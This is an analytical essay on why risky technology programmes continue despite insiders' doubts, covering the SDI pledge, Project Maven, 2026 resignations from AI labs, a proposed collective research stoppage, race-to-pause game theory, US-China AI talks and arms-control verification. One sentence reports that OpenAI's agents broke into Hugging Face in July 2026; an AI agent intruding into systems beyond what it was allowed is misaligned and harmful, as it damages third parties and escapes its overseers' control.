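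A hypothetical company has 1,000 staff, of whom 400 favour slowing down. Over a year, 80 of these 400 leave, along with 60 of the other 600. The company replaces all 140, and 20% of the replacements favour slowing down.

| | Favour slowing | Others | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 400 | 600 | 40% |
| After 140 people leave | 320 | 540 | 37.2% |
| After 140 people join | 348 | 652 | 34.8% |

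Support falls by 5.2 points although nobody has changed their mind. Departures account for a little over half of the fall, and recruitment for the rest. If supporters kept leaving at twice their colleagues' rate and recruits stayed the same, support would fall to 27% after three years and eventually settle at about 11%, which is lower than among the recruits.

This could help explain why a programme continues despite years of private doubt, but nobody has published the data needed to check whether it happens at frontier labs, such as the opinions of people who leave and of those who replace them. The example also leaves out what the 80 do next. They could advise a regulator or speak more freely to journalists, and their colleagues might take their reasons more seriously because they had given up so much.

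Hirschman pointed out that leaving an organization doesn't always let people escape the consequences of what it does. A researcher who leaves an AI company is still affected by its models, whereas a customer who stops buying a bad car no longer has to drive it. She may therefore have good reason to stay even when she expects to lose most arguments. But she can always use this reasoning to justify staying, even when her objections change nothing. Hirschman's example was American officials who privately opposed the Vietnam War but didn't resign, while the government tolerated their dissent and ignored it.

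### The pledge against Star Wars

In 1983 President Ronald Reagan proposed a missile shield that would make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics called Star Wars, paid for research on detecting and shooting down missiles. When its science office began recruiting academics in 1985, it received about 3,000 inquiries and presented them as a sign of enthusiasm. Researchers at Cornell and the University of Illinois responded with a pledge "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds".

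In the full text, which Thomsen (2018) reproduces in *The Strategic Defense Initiative*, the signers argued that no shield could reliably protect the population and that a partial one would speed up the arms race. They also argued that researchers who took the money would make the programme more politically acceptable, whatever their own views of it. Their refusal was therefore meant partly as a signal. The American Physical Society's *Interface with the Public* observes that scientists who only wanted to turn down the money could have done so without announcing it.

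By May 1986 more than 6,500 people had signed the pledge, including 57% of the faculty at the country's top 20 physics departments, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Scientists' 'Star Wars' Protests Not Likely to Cripple Program*. The physicist John Kogut, one of the organisers, later put the total at nearly 7,000 in *Say No to a 'Dumb, Dangerous' Program*. The Scientist's *U.K. Petition Rejects SDI* reported that more than 500 British scientists had made a similar promise.

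The SDI office had little trouble finding other people. In the first months of 1986 it received 3,000 unsolicited research proposals and could fund only 10%. If half of the applicants had withdrawn, it would still have had five proposals for every grant. Its chief scientist, James Ionson, said that most signers of the pledge worked in irrelevant fields, and another official said that very little SDI research was basic. Both had an interest in playing down the pledge, but the surplus of applicants makes it believable that the pledge did little to hinder the program.

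Professors could refuse without losing much because they could apply for other grants, but refusing was harder for staff at national and industrial laboratories, whose refusal might have mattered more. Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize* explained that these staff usually had little control over where their funding came from, so a pledge might have meant resigning. About a dozen scientists instead sponsored a letter for laboratory staff to sign, asking Congress to limit the programme to exploratory research.

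There were also many willing replacements because physicists disagreed about the research. A telephone survey of 549 randomly chosen members of the American Physical Society found that 54% thought SDI was a step in the wrong direction and 29% disagreed. But 77% favoured basic laboratory research on it, the work that signers were refusing. William Shurcliff, a retired physicist, got a far more lopsided result from members of the National Academy of Sciences, with 461 opposed and 20 in favour. However, he had told them in his first sentence that SDI was doomed to failure, and only about a third replied. Jack Ruina shared the concern about SDI's goals, but in *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom* he urged caution about pressing colleagues to join the boycott. Such pressure could also have led people who privately wanted the grants to sign.

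The pledge may have worked better on Congress than on the supply of scientists. The Missile Defense Agency's *Historical Funding for MDA FY85-16* gives these figures, in billions of dollars:

| Fiscal year | President's request | Congress provided | Share provided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 78% |
| 1986 | 3.7 | 2.8 | 76% |
| 1987 | 4.8 | 3.2 | 67% |
| 1988 | 5.2 | 3.6 | 69% |
| 1989 | 4.5 | 3.7 | 82% |

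Congress set the 1987 budget a few months after the signers announced their total, and it cut the request more deeply than it had for 1986. If it had provided the same share of the request as in 1986, the programme would have received about $400 million more. The pledge might explain some of that difference, but so might the deficit law of December 1985. The request had also grown by 30% in a year, which made it an obvious target for cuts. Spending still rose every year until 1990. The agency that inherited the work asked for $13.2 billion for 2026, according to Military Times, though inflation accounts for part of that increase.

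### Google and Project Maven

In 2017 Google began working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to identify objects in drone footage. More than 3,000 employees signed a petition against the work in 2018 (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021, *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*), and about a dozen resigned. That June Google told staff it would not renew the contract, which ended in 2019. It also published principles that ruled out designing AI for weapons.

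The employees succeeded mainly by protesting, and their threat to leave was credible because other technology companies wanted to hire them. Granting their request also cost Google little. Maven reportedly brought in about $9 million at first, while Google's parent company had revenue of more than $100 billion a year. The executives they appealed to could end the contract without needing a rival or a government to act.

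The Pentagon continued the project, and the data analysis company Palantir took over some of the work. In 2024 the US Army awarded Palantir a contract worth up to $480 million for Maven software, and in 2025 the government raised that limit to about $1.3 billion. The protest may have delayed the project while a new contractor caught up, but nobody seems to have measured the delay. The protest did change who did the work, which was enough for employees who didn't want to help build military AI themselves, but it did little to keep the military from having it.

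Google's restraint didn't last either. In April 2024 it fired about 50 employees after sit-ins over a cloud contract with the Israeli government, and in February 2025 it removed the ban on weapons from its AI principles. Two executives explained the new principles by citing global competition and arguing that democracies should lead in AI. The terms of later defence contracts made it harder for employees to object.

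Researchers may also overestimate how many of them would leave. In autumn 2019, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 people who had published at leading AI conferences. If their organisation decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons, 31% said they would resign or threaten to resign, and 25% said they would speak out publicly. At Google, fewer than one in 200 petitioners had resigned over Maven. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since Maven analysed images, Google gave in before most petitioners had to decide, and the 31% includes people who would only threaten to resign. Still, the survey is weak evidence that a company would lose a third of its researchers.

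### Leaving Anthropic and OpenAI

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years there and at OpenAI researching pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. He wrote on X that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Two days later Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported that 100 million people had seen his posts. On 13 September the blogger paddo's *I Agree With Jacob* (2026) put the figure at 169 million, 28 times the audience for the safety researcher Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in 2024.

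Coxon's work advanced the models, so his departure probably delayed Anthropic, perhaps by days. Most of its effect must have come from the publicity. Coxon publicly explained why he was leaving, whereas Rotblat had promised not to tell his colleagues at Los Alamos his reasons.

Publicity can only persuade people who don't already agree. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that he mostly agreed with Coxon, but then published a plan for the company to keep developing AI. Paddo concludes that the two men had never disagreed about the facts. Coxon wrote that people at Anthropic understood the stakes but believed that nobody else would act responsibly and that they therefore had to build the technology themselves.

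This argument is stronger than the chemical weapons scientist's, because he said his replacement would do the same harm, while Anthropic's staff believe theirs would do more. MacAskill uses Oskar Schindler to show that such reasoning can be sound. Schindler ran factories for the Nazis, deliberately made them less productive than another manager would have, and used the profits to save 1,200 Jews. Someone who stays for this reason should therefore be able to name something she does differently. An engineer who stays to make AI safer, but trains the same models on the same schedule as her replacement would, has only the scientist's weaker excuse. MacAskill also warns that people can lose their ideals by working among colleagues who don't share them, and suggests that they announce their intentions publicly so that they would be embarrassed to abandon them.

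Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gave a warning similar to Coxon's without leaving. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes him as saying that the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade was more than 10%, and that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. At Anthropic, at least, a senior researcher could say this and keep his job. But he was replying to Coxon's posts, and far fewer people might have noticed his warning if Coxon had stayed.

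By early October David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary. Robinson's departure involves a different trade-off from Coxon's, because safety reports don't make models more capable. If a less critical person replaces him, the public may learn less about OpenAI's models. But if he thought the reports made a badly run company look careful, he might have done more good by withdrawing his help, as the SDI signers hoped to do.

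On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. In the hypothetical company above, if all 400 supporters of slowing down took this advice and the company replaced them as before, support would fall to 8%. But the company would also have to replace 40% of its staff, which would take far longer than hiring one engineer and would be hard to hide from investors or governments. The advice is therefore most likely to slow AI if many capabilities researchers follow it at about the same time. If only a few safety researchers leave, the company may lose its internal critics and hardly slow down.

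Coxon asked researchers whether they should keep working because "it's happening anyway" or call for different conditions, which they could do without resigning.

### A pledge to stop together

A proposal from May 2026 would let researchers refuse together. Each would promise to stop working on more capable models for a set number of months, but only once enough people across the frontier labs had made the same promise. They could take unpaid leave, walk out, or come to work and do only safety research. A website would show how many people at each company had pledged, without naming the companies. Before launching the pledge, the organisers would survey researchers on what conditions they would accept.

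With the pledge, nobody would have to walk out alone. It would also avoid some of the damage of separate resignations, because people who favour slowing down would still work at the company afterwards, unless it fired them. In the earlier example, if 25 of the 50 engineers stopped for 13 weeks, the team would lose six and a half weeks' work. The company could hardly hire and train 25 replacements in that time. Even if too few people signed to trigger the walkout, the running total would show how many were willing to give something up, which signatures on *Pacing the Frontier* don't show.

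The organisers would have to confirm that every signer worked at a frontier lab while hiding the signers' names from their employers. The obvious method would be to check work email addresses, but every way of doing so carries some risk. Employers who identified signers early could dismiss them before enough people had signed to trigger the walkout. Foreign staff could lose their visas along with their jobs, and researchers in China might also attract their government's attention.

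Some signers might not stop work. If the trigger were 500 signers and one in five backed out, 400 would walk out with fewer colleagues than promised, and some might return to work. Others might want the stoppage but leave their colleagues to take the risk. Glover contrasted not voting, which burdens nobody, with not helping to push a car uphill, which makes the work harder for everyone else. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of notes for an ethics course, objects that not doing one's share can be unfair even when it burdens nobody. Staying out of a walkout does burden others, since each missing person makes those who walk out easier to punish.

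The pledge would also have to cover enough companies. The proposal lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. One reader estimated that the less cautious developers were two to five months behind the leaders, so a year-long stoppage would also need their staff, who may be the least likely to sign. The same reader suggested that progress might depend more on computing power and data than on researchers. If so, the remaining staff could keep large training runs going. The proposal's author accepted that researchers might be losing their power to slow progress. Each research task a company hands to AI makes it less dependent on people who might walk out.

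## Why each continues when all might prefer to stop

A rival can replace a company that gives up a dangerous project, just as a new engineer can replace one who resigns. If the rival builds the same thing three months later, the company has given up its lead for a three-month delay. When every company reasons this way, they may all carry on even though each would prefer that they all stopped. This collective action problem is easier to escape if each company would stop once it trusted the others to stop, and much harder if each would keep going to get ahead while the others stopped.

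### Two labs and two games

In a prisoner's dilemma, racing is the best choice whatever the rival does, whereas in an assurance game each side prefers to slow down if it is confident enough that the other will too. AI companies could be in either game, depending on how dangerous they think racing is, though Axios described their position as "the classic prisoner's dilemma".

Suppose two labs must each choose whether to pause or race without knowing the other's choice. Each gets a payoff of 3 if both pause and 1 if both race. If only one pauses, it gets 0, and the other gets 4 unless it causes a catastrophe, in which case it also gets 0. If the chance of catastrophe is p, racing alone is worth 4(1 − p) on average.

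| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Pause** | 3 | 0 |
| **Race** | 4(1 − p) | 1 |

If the rival races, a lab gets 1 by racing and 0 by pausing. If the rival pauses, a lab gets 4(1 − p) by racing and 3 by pausing, so racing is better only when p is below 25%. Below that level the labs are in a prisoner's dilemma. When p is 10%, for example, racing alone is worth 3.6, so each lab would race even if it were certain that the other would pause. Both labs therefore race and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both paused.

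At 50%, racing alone is worth only 2, and each lab does best by doing whatever its rival does. If the rival pauses with probability q, pausing is worth 3q on average and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q), or 1 + q. The two are equal when q is 50%, and pausing is better above that. For other levels of danger, pausing is better when

q > 1/(4p)

A lab that puts the danger at 30% must be more than 83% sure that its rival will also pause before it pauses itself. If it puts the danger at 90%, it needs to be only about 28% sure.

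The remedy therefore depends on which game the labs are in. Trust would not stop labs that put the danger at 10%, because they would keep racing even if they trusted a rival to stop. They need a penalty for racing, or evidence that racing is more dangerous than they thought. Labs that put the danger at 50% might stop if each could see the other stopping.

The labs may also disagree about the risk. If one puts it at 10% and the other at 50%, the optimistic lab will race regardless, and the cautious lab, knowing this, will race too.

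### What the example leaves out

The payoffs are invented, and some are doubtful. The value of a joint race stays at 1 however dangerous racing is, although two labs cutting corners are probably at least as dangerous as one. A lab also values a catastrophe at 0, no worse than pausing alone. The public would presumably consider a catastrophe far worse than one company losing its lead, so labs might race when everyone else would want them to stop.

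The example also assumes that a lab gets nothing from pausing alone, but it could keep selling its existing models. If those sales were worth more than 1, a lab facing a rival that was certain to race would do better to pause, whatever the danger. If the danger were also above 25%, pausing would be the best choice whatever the rival did.

Trust is harder with more rivals. If a lab has seven rivals and each is 90% likely to pause, independently of the others, the chance that all seven pause is only 48%. That is slightly too low to justify pausing for a lab that puts the danger at 50% and would benefit from a joint pause only if every rival joined.

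Finally, real labs have more than two options. They can keep racing but spend more or less time on safety.

### Racing to the precipice

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled that choice in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In their model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

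A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. When μ is large, capability matters more than cutting corners.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All the teams then choose the same level of safety and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team reduces its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. But the team would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and those wins are now riskier by ε. The gain and the loss balance when

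s × e/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(e × n)

If μ/(e × n) is more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. Otherwise the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(e × n). With μ and e both equal to 1, that chance is 50% for two teams and 80% for five.

A team that knows only its own capability takes bigger risks when it is weak. If every team knows every other team's capability, the strongest always wins, but its lead limits how careful it can be. With a lead of Δ over the second team and an enmity of e, it chooses a safety level of Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1. If it were any more careful, the second team would find it worthwhile to cut its own precautions and overtake it. When enmity is 1, a lead of 0.2 means an 80% chance of disaster and a lead of 0.6 means 40%.

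The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster when μ is 1:

| Teams | Enmity | Teams know no one's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Ignorance is the safest condition in every row because teams can't tell when cutting corners would help them. More teams usually mean more risk, except when skill matters a great deal and teams know only their own capability. With μ at 6 and enmity at 0.5, for example, the chance of disaster falls from 2.1% with two teams to 0.5% with five, because only weak teams take risks and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

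Armstrong and colleagues point out that they gave all teams the same enmity and modelled only the final equilibrium, not how the race unfolds. Their assumption that carelessness always saves time is also doubtful. OpenAI had to halt some of its research in July 2026 after its agents broke into Hugging Face, so weak precautions delayed its work. The model has a single finish line, whereas AI companies have been overtaking one another for years.

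In the model, a bigger lead over the nearest rival allows more safety. For OpenAI or Anthropic, that rival is usually another American company. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, recommends extending the American lead over China to give the United States more time to manage the risks. But a two-year lead over China would do little to make OpenAI or Anthropic more careful if the two companies were a month apart.

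### What executives and employees said in 2026

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would advocate a pause if every company and country joined. He replied "I think so", according to Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help*. Dario Amodei of Anthropic thought an enforceable agreement with other countries would be very hard to reach.

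Amodei was more hopeful about his American rivals. Stellar Moments, a website, quotes him as saying that he couldn't slow down because geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace. If the United States stopped selling them chips, he said, the competition would be between him and Hassabis, "which I'm very confident that we can work out". In effect, he thinks the American labs are in an assurance game and could trust one another but not China.

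*Pacing the Frontier*, which employees signed in July, similarly argues that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone (text reproduced by Mowshowitz). Its request makes most sense in an assurance game, where tools that let each lab see what the others are doing could be enough to make them all slow down.

These statements don't show which game the companies are in, because a lab gains when its rival pauses, whether or not it intends to pause itself. At a 10% chance of catastrophe, a racing lab gets 3.6 if its rival pauses and 1 if the rival doesn't, so a lab that planned to cheat would also say it favoured a joint pause. Letting outside inspectors into its data centres would be better evidence, because a cheat would lose much more from inspection than an honest lab would.

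### Whether China would pause

On 8 September 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, rejected a pause because "the Chinese won't pause". Axios also quoted him as saying that if China pulled ahead on AI, "nothing else matters". If he is right that China would race regardless, racing is America's better choice in the example, however dangerous it is.

Some evidence supports his view. Xi Jinping, China's president, wants his country to lead the world in AI, and China is putting enormous resources into its AI companies. American officials accuse those companies of copying American models. But a country that expected the United States to race would do all this even if it preferred a joint pause, so this behaviour is weak evidence of how China would respond if the United States offered one.

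China's regulations are evidence that it will sometimes delay its own companies. Sheehan (2026), in *Trump’s AI Order Won’t Stymie U.S. Competition with China*, counts more than half a dozen binding national regulations on AI. The most important, from 2023, requires companies to test a model with thousands of sensitive questions before public release, and the model must answer at least 90% "correctly". Some companies waited months for approval and others gave up on generative AI. However, the rules were mainly meant to protect censorship, and they delayed the release of models. Limiting the models' capabilities would be a much bigger sacrifice.

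Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) suggests that China's Communist Party has a selfish reason to cooperate, since an AI that escaped control could cause chaos across the country and threaten the party's hold on power. The party may also think that such an AI is most likely to come from an American company under pressure to release models quickly. In a speech that year, Xi said that AI must always remain under human control. Around the beginning of September, the state broadcaster CCTV published two conditions for talks. The two sides had to separate genuine security threats from technological competition, and the United States had to show that any rules would bind its own companies equally.

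A speech and a broadcaster's post do not commit China to anything, and the think tank inferred the party's motives from its general interests. Still, a country that had ruled out every limit would have little reason to set conditions, unless it was trying to delay.

A Chinese official could just as easily claim that the Americans won't pause, and quote Bessent as evidence. Each government may be right that the other is racing but wrong about why. In the assurance game, two labs that each expect the other to race will both race, so both predictions will come true. Neither government appears to have offered the other a verifiable joint pause, so Bessent's claim remains untested.

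### The talks so far

Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reported that the US and China had agreed to new talks on AI safety when Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May. Officials held the first talks in September, during trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). After Xi visited Washington later that month, both governments announced a continuing dialogue on AI, which the White House prefers to call "super intelligence", and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to warrant using the channel.

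In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to share their methods of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Their dialogue contains no commitment to slow AI development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety while Trump opposed global rules, EconoTimes reported in *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

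The next day Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. This would restrict how armed forces use the technology, but not how fast companies improve it. In the same week the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). It is unclear whether the AI dialogue held the separate round planned for November. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

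The incident channel could stop one country from mistaking an accident for an attack. But it depends on each side choosing to report, so it would not reveal whether a lab had secretly continued a training run.

### Verification and the 1963 test ban

Verification means checking whether the parties to an agreement are keeping it. It can help even labs in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose both labs have agreed to pause and the chance of catastrophe is 10%, so that cheating is worth 3.6. If the other lab has a chance d of catching the cheat early enough to start racing too, the cheat expects

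3.6(1 − d) + d = 3.6 − 2.6d

When d is above about 23%, this is less than the 3 it gets by keeping the agreement. Even if racing carried no danger, a one-in-three chance of being caught would remove the advantage. Inspectors can therefore miss some violations, but they have to catch the rest quickly.

The nuclear powers had to solve this problem when they tried to stop testing bombs. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific showered a Japanese fishing boat with radioactive ash, and fallout became a worldwide concern. In 1957 the American chemist Linus Pauling drafted an appeal for an international agreement to stop nuclear tests. The following January he gave the United Nations a petition, signed by more than 9,000 scientists, that asked all countries to stop together. Most of the signers didn't build bombs, and some scientists who did, such as Edward Teller, campaigned for testing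 to continue.

Later in 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing while they negotiated a treaty. They had no inspectors on one another's territory, yet the pause lasted almost three years. In September 1961 the Soviet Union began a large series of tests that it had prepared during the talks. The United States resumed testing within two weeks. So countries can pause for years without formal verification, but one of them can secretly prepare to resume during the pause.

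The negotiators' main technical problem was underground tests. An explosion in the atmosphere releases radioactive debris that aircraft can collect thousands of kilometres away. An underground explosion causes a tremor, which scientists at the time couldn't always distinguish from an earthquake with their instruments. The Americans wanted to send inspectors to the sites of suspicious tremors, but the Soviet government suspected they would be spies. By early 1963 the United States wanted seven inspections a year and the Soviet Union would accept three.

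That August the three countries signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It left out underground tests and needed no inspectors, because each country could check the others with its own instruments.

The exclusion of underground tests is good evidence that verification matters, but there were other reasons for it. Underground tests released much less fallout, so the treaty could address the public's main fear without banning them. American military leaders also wanted to keep testing and made their support conditional on a vigorous underground programme. If inspections had been the only obstacle, the two sides might have settled on five a year. Verification is probably a better explanation for the success of a partial ban than for the failure of a complete one.

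The treaty gave Pauling's signers much of what they wanted on fallout, but it did little to slow weapons development. The United States and the Soviet Union each carried out more tests after 1963 than before. France and China refused to sign, and China exploded its first bomb in 1964. Pauling's petition helped make fallout a political issue, but the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had also frightened both governments into wanting an agreement. It is therefore hard to say how much difference the scientists made.

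Training an AI is more like an underground nuclear test than an atmospheric one, because satellites can photograph a large data centre but can't detect what its chips are computing. IFP recommends that American intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor foreign computing from outside, and that the government and companies jointly build a data centre whose activity others could fully verify. The 1963 treaty suggests that countries could agree first on what they can already observe, such as the construction of the largest data centres, and that companies would then move their work to whatever the agreement left out.

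Verifying a slowdown may conflict with the finding that ignorance of capabilities is safest. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, wants the United States and China to agree to a "verified slowdown" that would delay superintelligence until 2040. Axios' *First look* quotes a member of the group as saying that companies should be transparent about "everything but the model weights", the numbers that a model learns in training. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, that much openness could reduce the leader's advantage and so make the leader less careful. An agreement that limited the companies' speed would remove this danger. Without one, it would be safer if inspectors checked only whether a lab was keeping within a limit and did not publish how capable its models were.

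### The missile gap

Mistakes about a rival can also drive a race. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in 1957, American intelligence agencies estimated that it could have hundreds of long-range missiles within a few years. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged this belief by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in the 1960 presidential election.

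The United States was in fact ahead. In September 1961, with the help of satellite photographs, American intelligence reduced its estimate of Soviet launchers for these missiles to between 10 and 25. The true number was probably about four. But the mistaken belief in a Soviet lead had helped to start an arms race. Kennedy had already accelerated America's missile programmes before the estimate was reduced, and the United States went on to deploy more than a thousand long-range missiles. The Soviet Union, which really was behind, built up its own force and overtook the American total around 1970.

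*Racing to the Precipice* doesn't cover this kind of error. The teams in its model may not know how capable their rivals are, but they know the true odds and never believe anything false. The Americans of 1960 were confident but wrong, and better information gave them less reason to hurry. Scientists on the Manhattan Project had made a similar mistake about Germany's bomb programme.

Bessent's statements about China also deserve checking. In September 2026 he gave the danger of China pulling ahead as a reason not to pause, but in November he said that China's efforts to build its own chips were "probably many years behind". If they are, the United States may be able to slow down for a while without losing its lead. But that lead doesn't depend only on chips, and Sheehan thinks Chinese companies had largely caught up by early 2025, before American ones regained some of their advantage. It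 is also risky to underestimate a rival, as American officials did before the first Soviet atomic bomb.

### Competition as an excuse

A company that wants to carry on anyway can blame its rivals. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly and a critic of the AI industry, wrote that technology companies have a long history of saying one thing and paying lobbyists "to do the very opposite". According to Axios, he pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits in several states. Companies trapped in a race should welcome rules that bind all of them, because in both games everyone does better if all pause than if all race. Opposing such rules suggests that a company doesn't mind racing as much as it claims.

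The companies' excuses can be true even when they are convenient. A lab that sincerely wants a joint pause will race if it expects its rivals to, just as a cynical one would. Massachusetts can't audit a lab in Beijing. A company may also reject one badly written proposal and support a better one. OpenAI says it is working on safeguards that governments don't yet require, including a policy for publicly reporting serious incidents. American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to limit what they produce, so executives who wanted to slow down together might need the government's help. Anthropic has asked for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing".

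But competition is a better reason for a company not to stop all training for a year on its own, which could lose it its position, than for it to resist an audit that takes a few weeks. In May 2026 Trump cancelled the signing of an executive order that would have created a voluntary programme for government testing of new models up to 90 days before release. He said he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China. Two weeks later he signed a 30-day version. As Sheehan points out, Chinese companies had largely caught up with American ones while following far stricter rules than those in either version.

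## Procurement mandates and sunk investment

A government that orders a weapon because it fears a rival may keep building it after the fear has passed. By the time the engineers have second thoughts, or the rival turns out to be weaker than expected, companies have signed contracts and hired thousands of people, and much of the budget has been spent. Even if the rival has disappeared, stopping now means breaking contracts, cutting jobs and writing off the money spent, which it would not have meant at the start.

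### How a purchase becomes an obligation

Suppose an army wants a new radar, and many of the physicists it consults doubt that it will work. Officers first write a requirement stating what the radar must detect, at what range and by which year. Most of the argument then shifts from whether to have the radar at all to which design meets the requirement, and a physicist who thinks the whole idea is mistaken has little to contribute.

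A legislature gives an army radar programme a line in the budget, which pays for an office, a director and staff whose careers depend on it. Opponents now need a majority to end the programme. The company that wins the contract accepts delivery dates and orders parts from 200 subcontractors in 60 electoral districts, so 60 legislators have constituents who would lose work if the programme ended. A few years later, the factory is finishing its last radar and has nothing else to build, so the company proposes an improved version. The army can order it, or let a skilled workforce disperse and perhaps pay to rebuild it later.

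The army could still stop at any of these steps. American government contracts normally let the government cancel for its own convenience. It then pays for the work done and the cost of winding down, but not for the profit the company expected on the remaining work. The obstacle is mostly political, because each step adds people who would lose a job or a contract if the project were cancelled, while each taxpayer might save a few dollars.

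A procurement mandate is a buyer's binding requirement that fixes what a supplier must deliver or permit. Once a company has signed a contract containing one, an engineer with doubts about the work has to persuade her managers to break a promise to a customer, whereas before the bid she only had to persuade them to pass up some business.

### Kurth's follow-on hypothesis

The political scientist James Kurth studied why the United States so often orders improved versions of existing weapons. Kurth (1984) compared how well strategic, bureaucratic, democratic and economic explanations fit the major weapons decisions of the Kennedy, Johnson and Nixon administrations. In his own economic explanation, first published in 1971, he thought that the government treated each large aerospace production line as too important to lose, so a line about to run out of work received a new contract, usually for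 something similar to what it was already building. Kurth called this the follow-on imperative.

His evidence was a series of matches like these:

| Production line | Programme coming to an end | Next programme |
|---|---|---|
| General Dynamics, Texas | B-58 bomber | F-111 fighter-bomber |
| Lockheed, Georgia | C-141 transport aircraft | C-5A transport aircraft |
| Lockheed, California | Polaris missile | Poseidon missile |
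| Boeing | Early Minuteman missiles | Minuteman III missile |
| North American Rockwell | Apollo spacecraft | B-1 bomber |

The F-111 fits especially well. General Dynamics finished its last B-58 in the autumn of 1962, having just lost hundreds of millions of dollars on civilian airliners. Military evaluators preferred Boeing's design for the new aircraft, but in November the Secretary of Defense, Robert McNamara, gave the contract to General Dynamics. The decision also fits the "bail-out imperative" that Kurth proposed, by which the government gives contracts to companies in financial trouble. McNamara, however, said he chose the General Dynamics design because its Air Force and Navy versions had more parts in common, which would save money.

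The timing of the contracts is weaker evidence for the theory than it looks. If there are eight major production lines and each finishes a programme every six years, one of them runs out of work every nine months on average, so almost any new contract will come when some line is short of work. The theory does better at predicting which company wins, which is the test it has to pass, but a company that has just built one large transport aircraft may also win because it is likely to be the best at building a larger one.

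Some companies didn't get follow-on contracts. Curtiss-Wright was one of America's largest aircraft makers during the Second World War but later failed to win aircraft orders, which the political scientist Eugene Gholz has used as evidence against theories like Kurth's. President Jimmy Carter cancelled production of the B-1 bomber in 1977, but Rockwell kept working on prototypes and Ronald Reagan revived the plane four years later. In 2009 the Senate voted 58 to 40 to stop buying the F-22 fighter, although its maker said the programme had suppliers in 44 states.

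Kurth's hypothesis better explains who builds the next weapon than whether anyone builds it. Poseidon kept Lockheed's workers employed, but it also carried several warheads, which American planners wanted because the Soviet Union was building defences against missiles. Without Lockheed's production line, the planners might still have ordered such a missile, perhaps later or from another company.

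### The Safeguard vote

The dispute over Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear missiles, is a test of whether a programme with a contractor and a budget can survive the opposition of leading scientists. Bell Laboratories and its sister company Western Electric had worked on the Army's Nike air defence missiles since 1945, and in the late 1950s they began developing a version that could intercept ballistic missiles. Eisenhower and Kennedy both funded the research but refused to deploy the system. In 1966 Congress voted about $168 million towards production, but McNamara declined to spend it.

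Herbert York, the former Livermore director, recalled that at a White House meeting in January 1967 Lyndon Johnson asked past and present science advisers and Pentagon research chiefs whether a defence against Soviet missiles would work and whether he should deploy it. They told him no. That September McNamara nevertheless announced a smaller system, Sentinel, meant mainly to defend against China. In the same speech he warned of "a kind of mad momentum" in the development of nuclear weapons.

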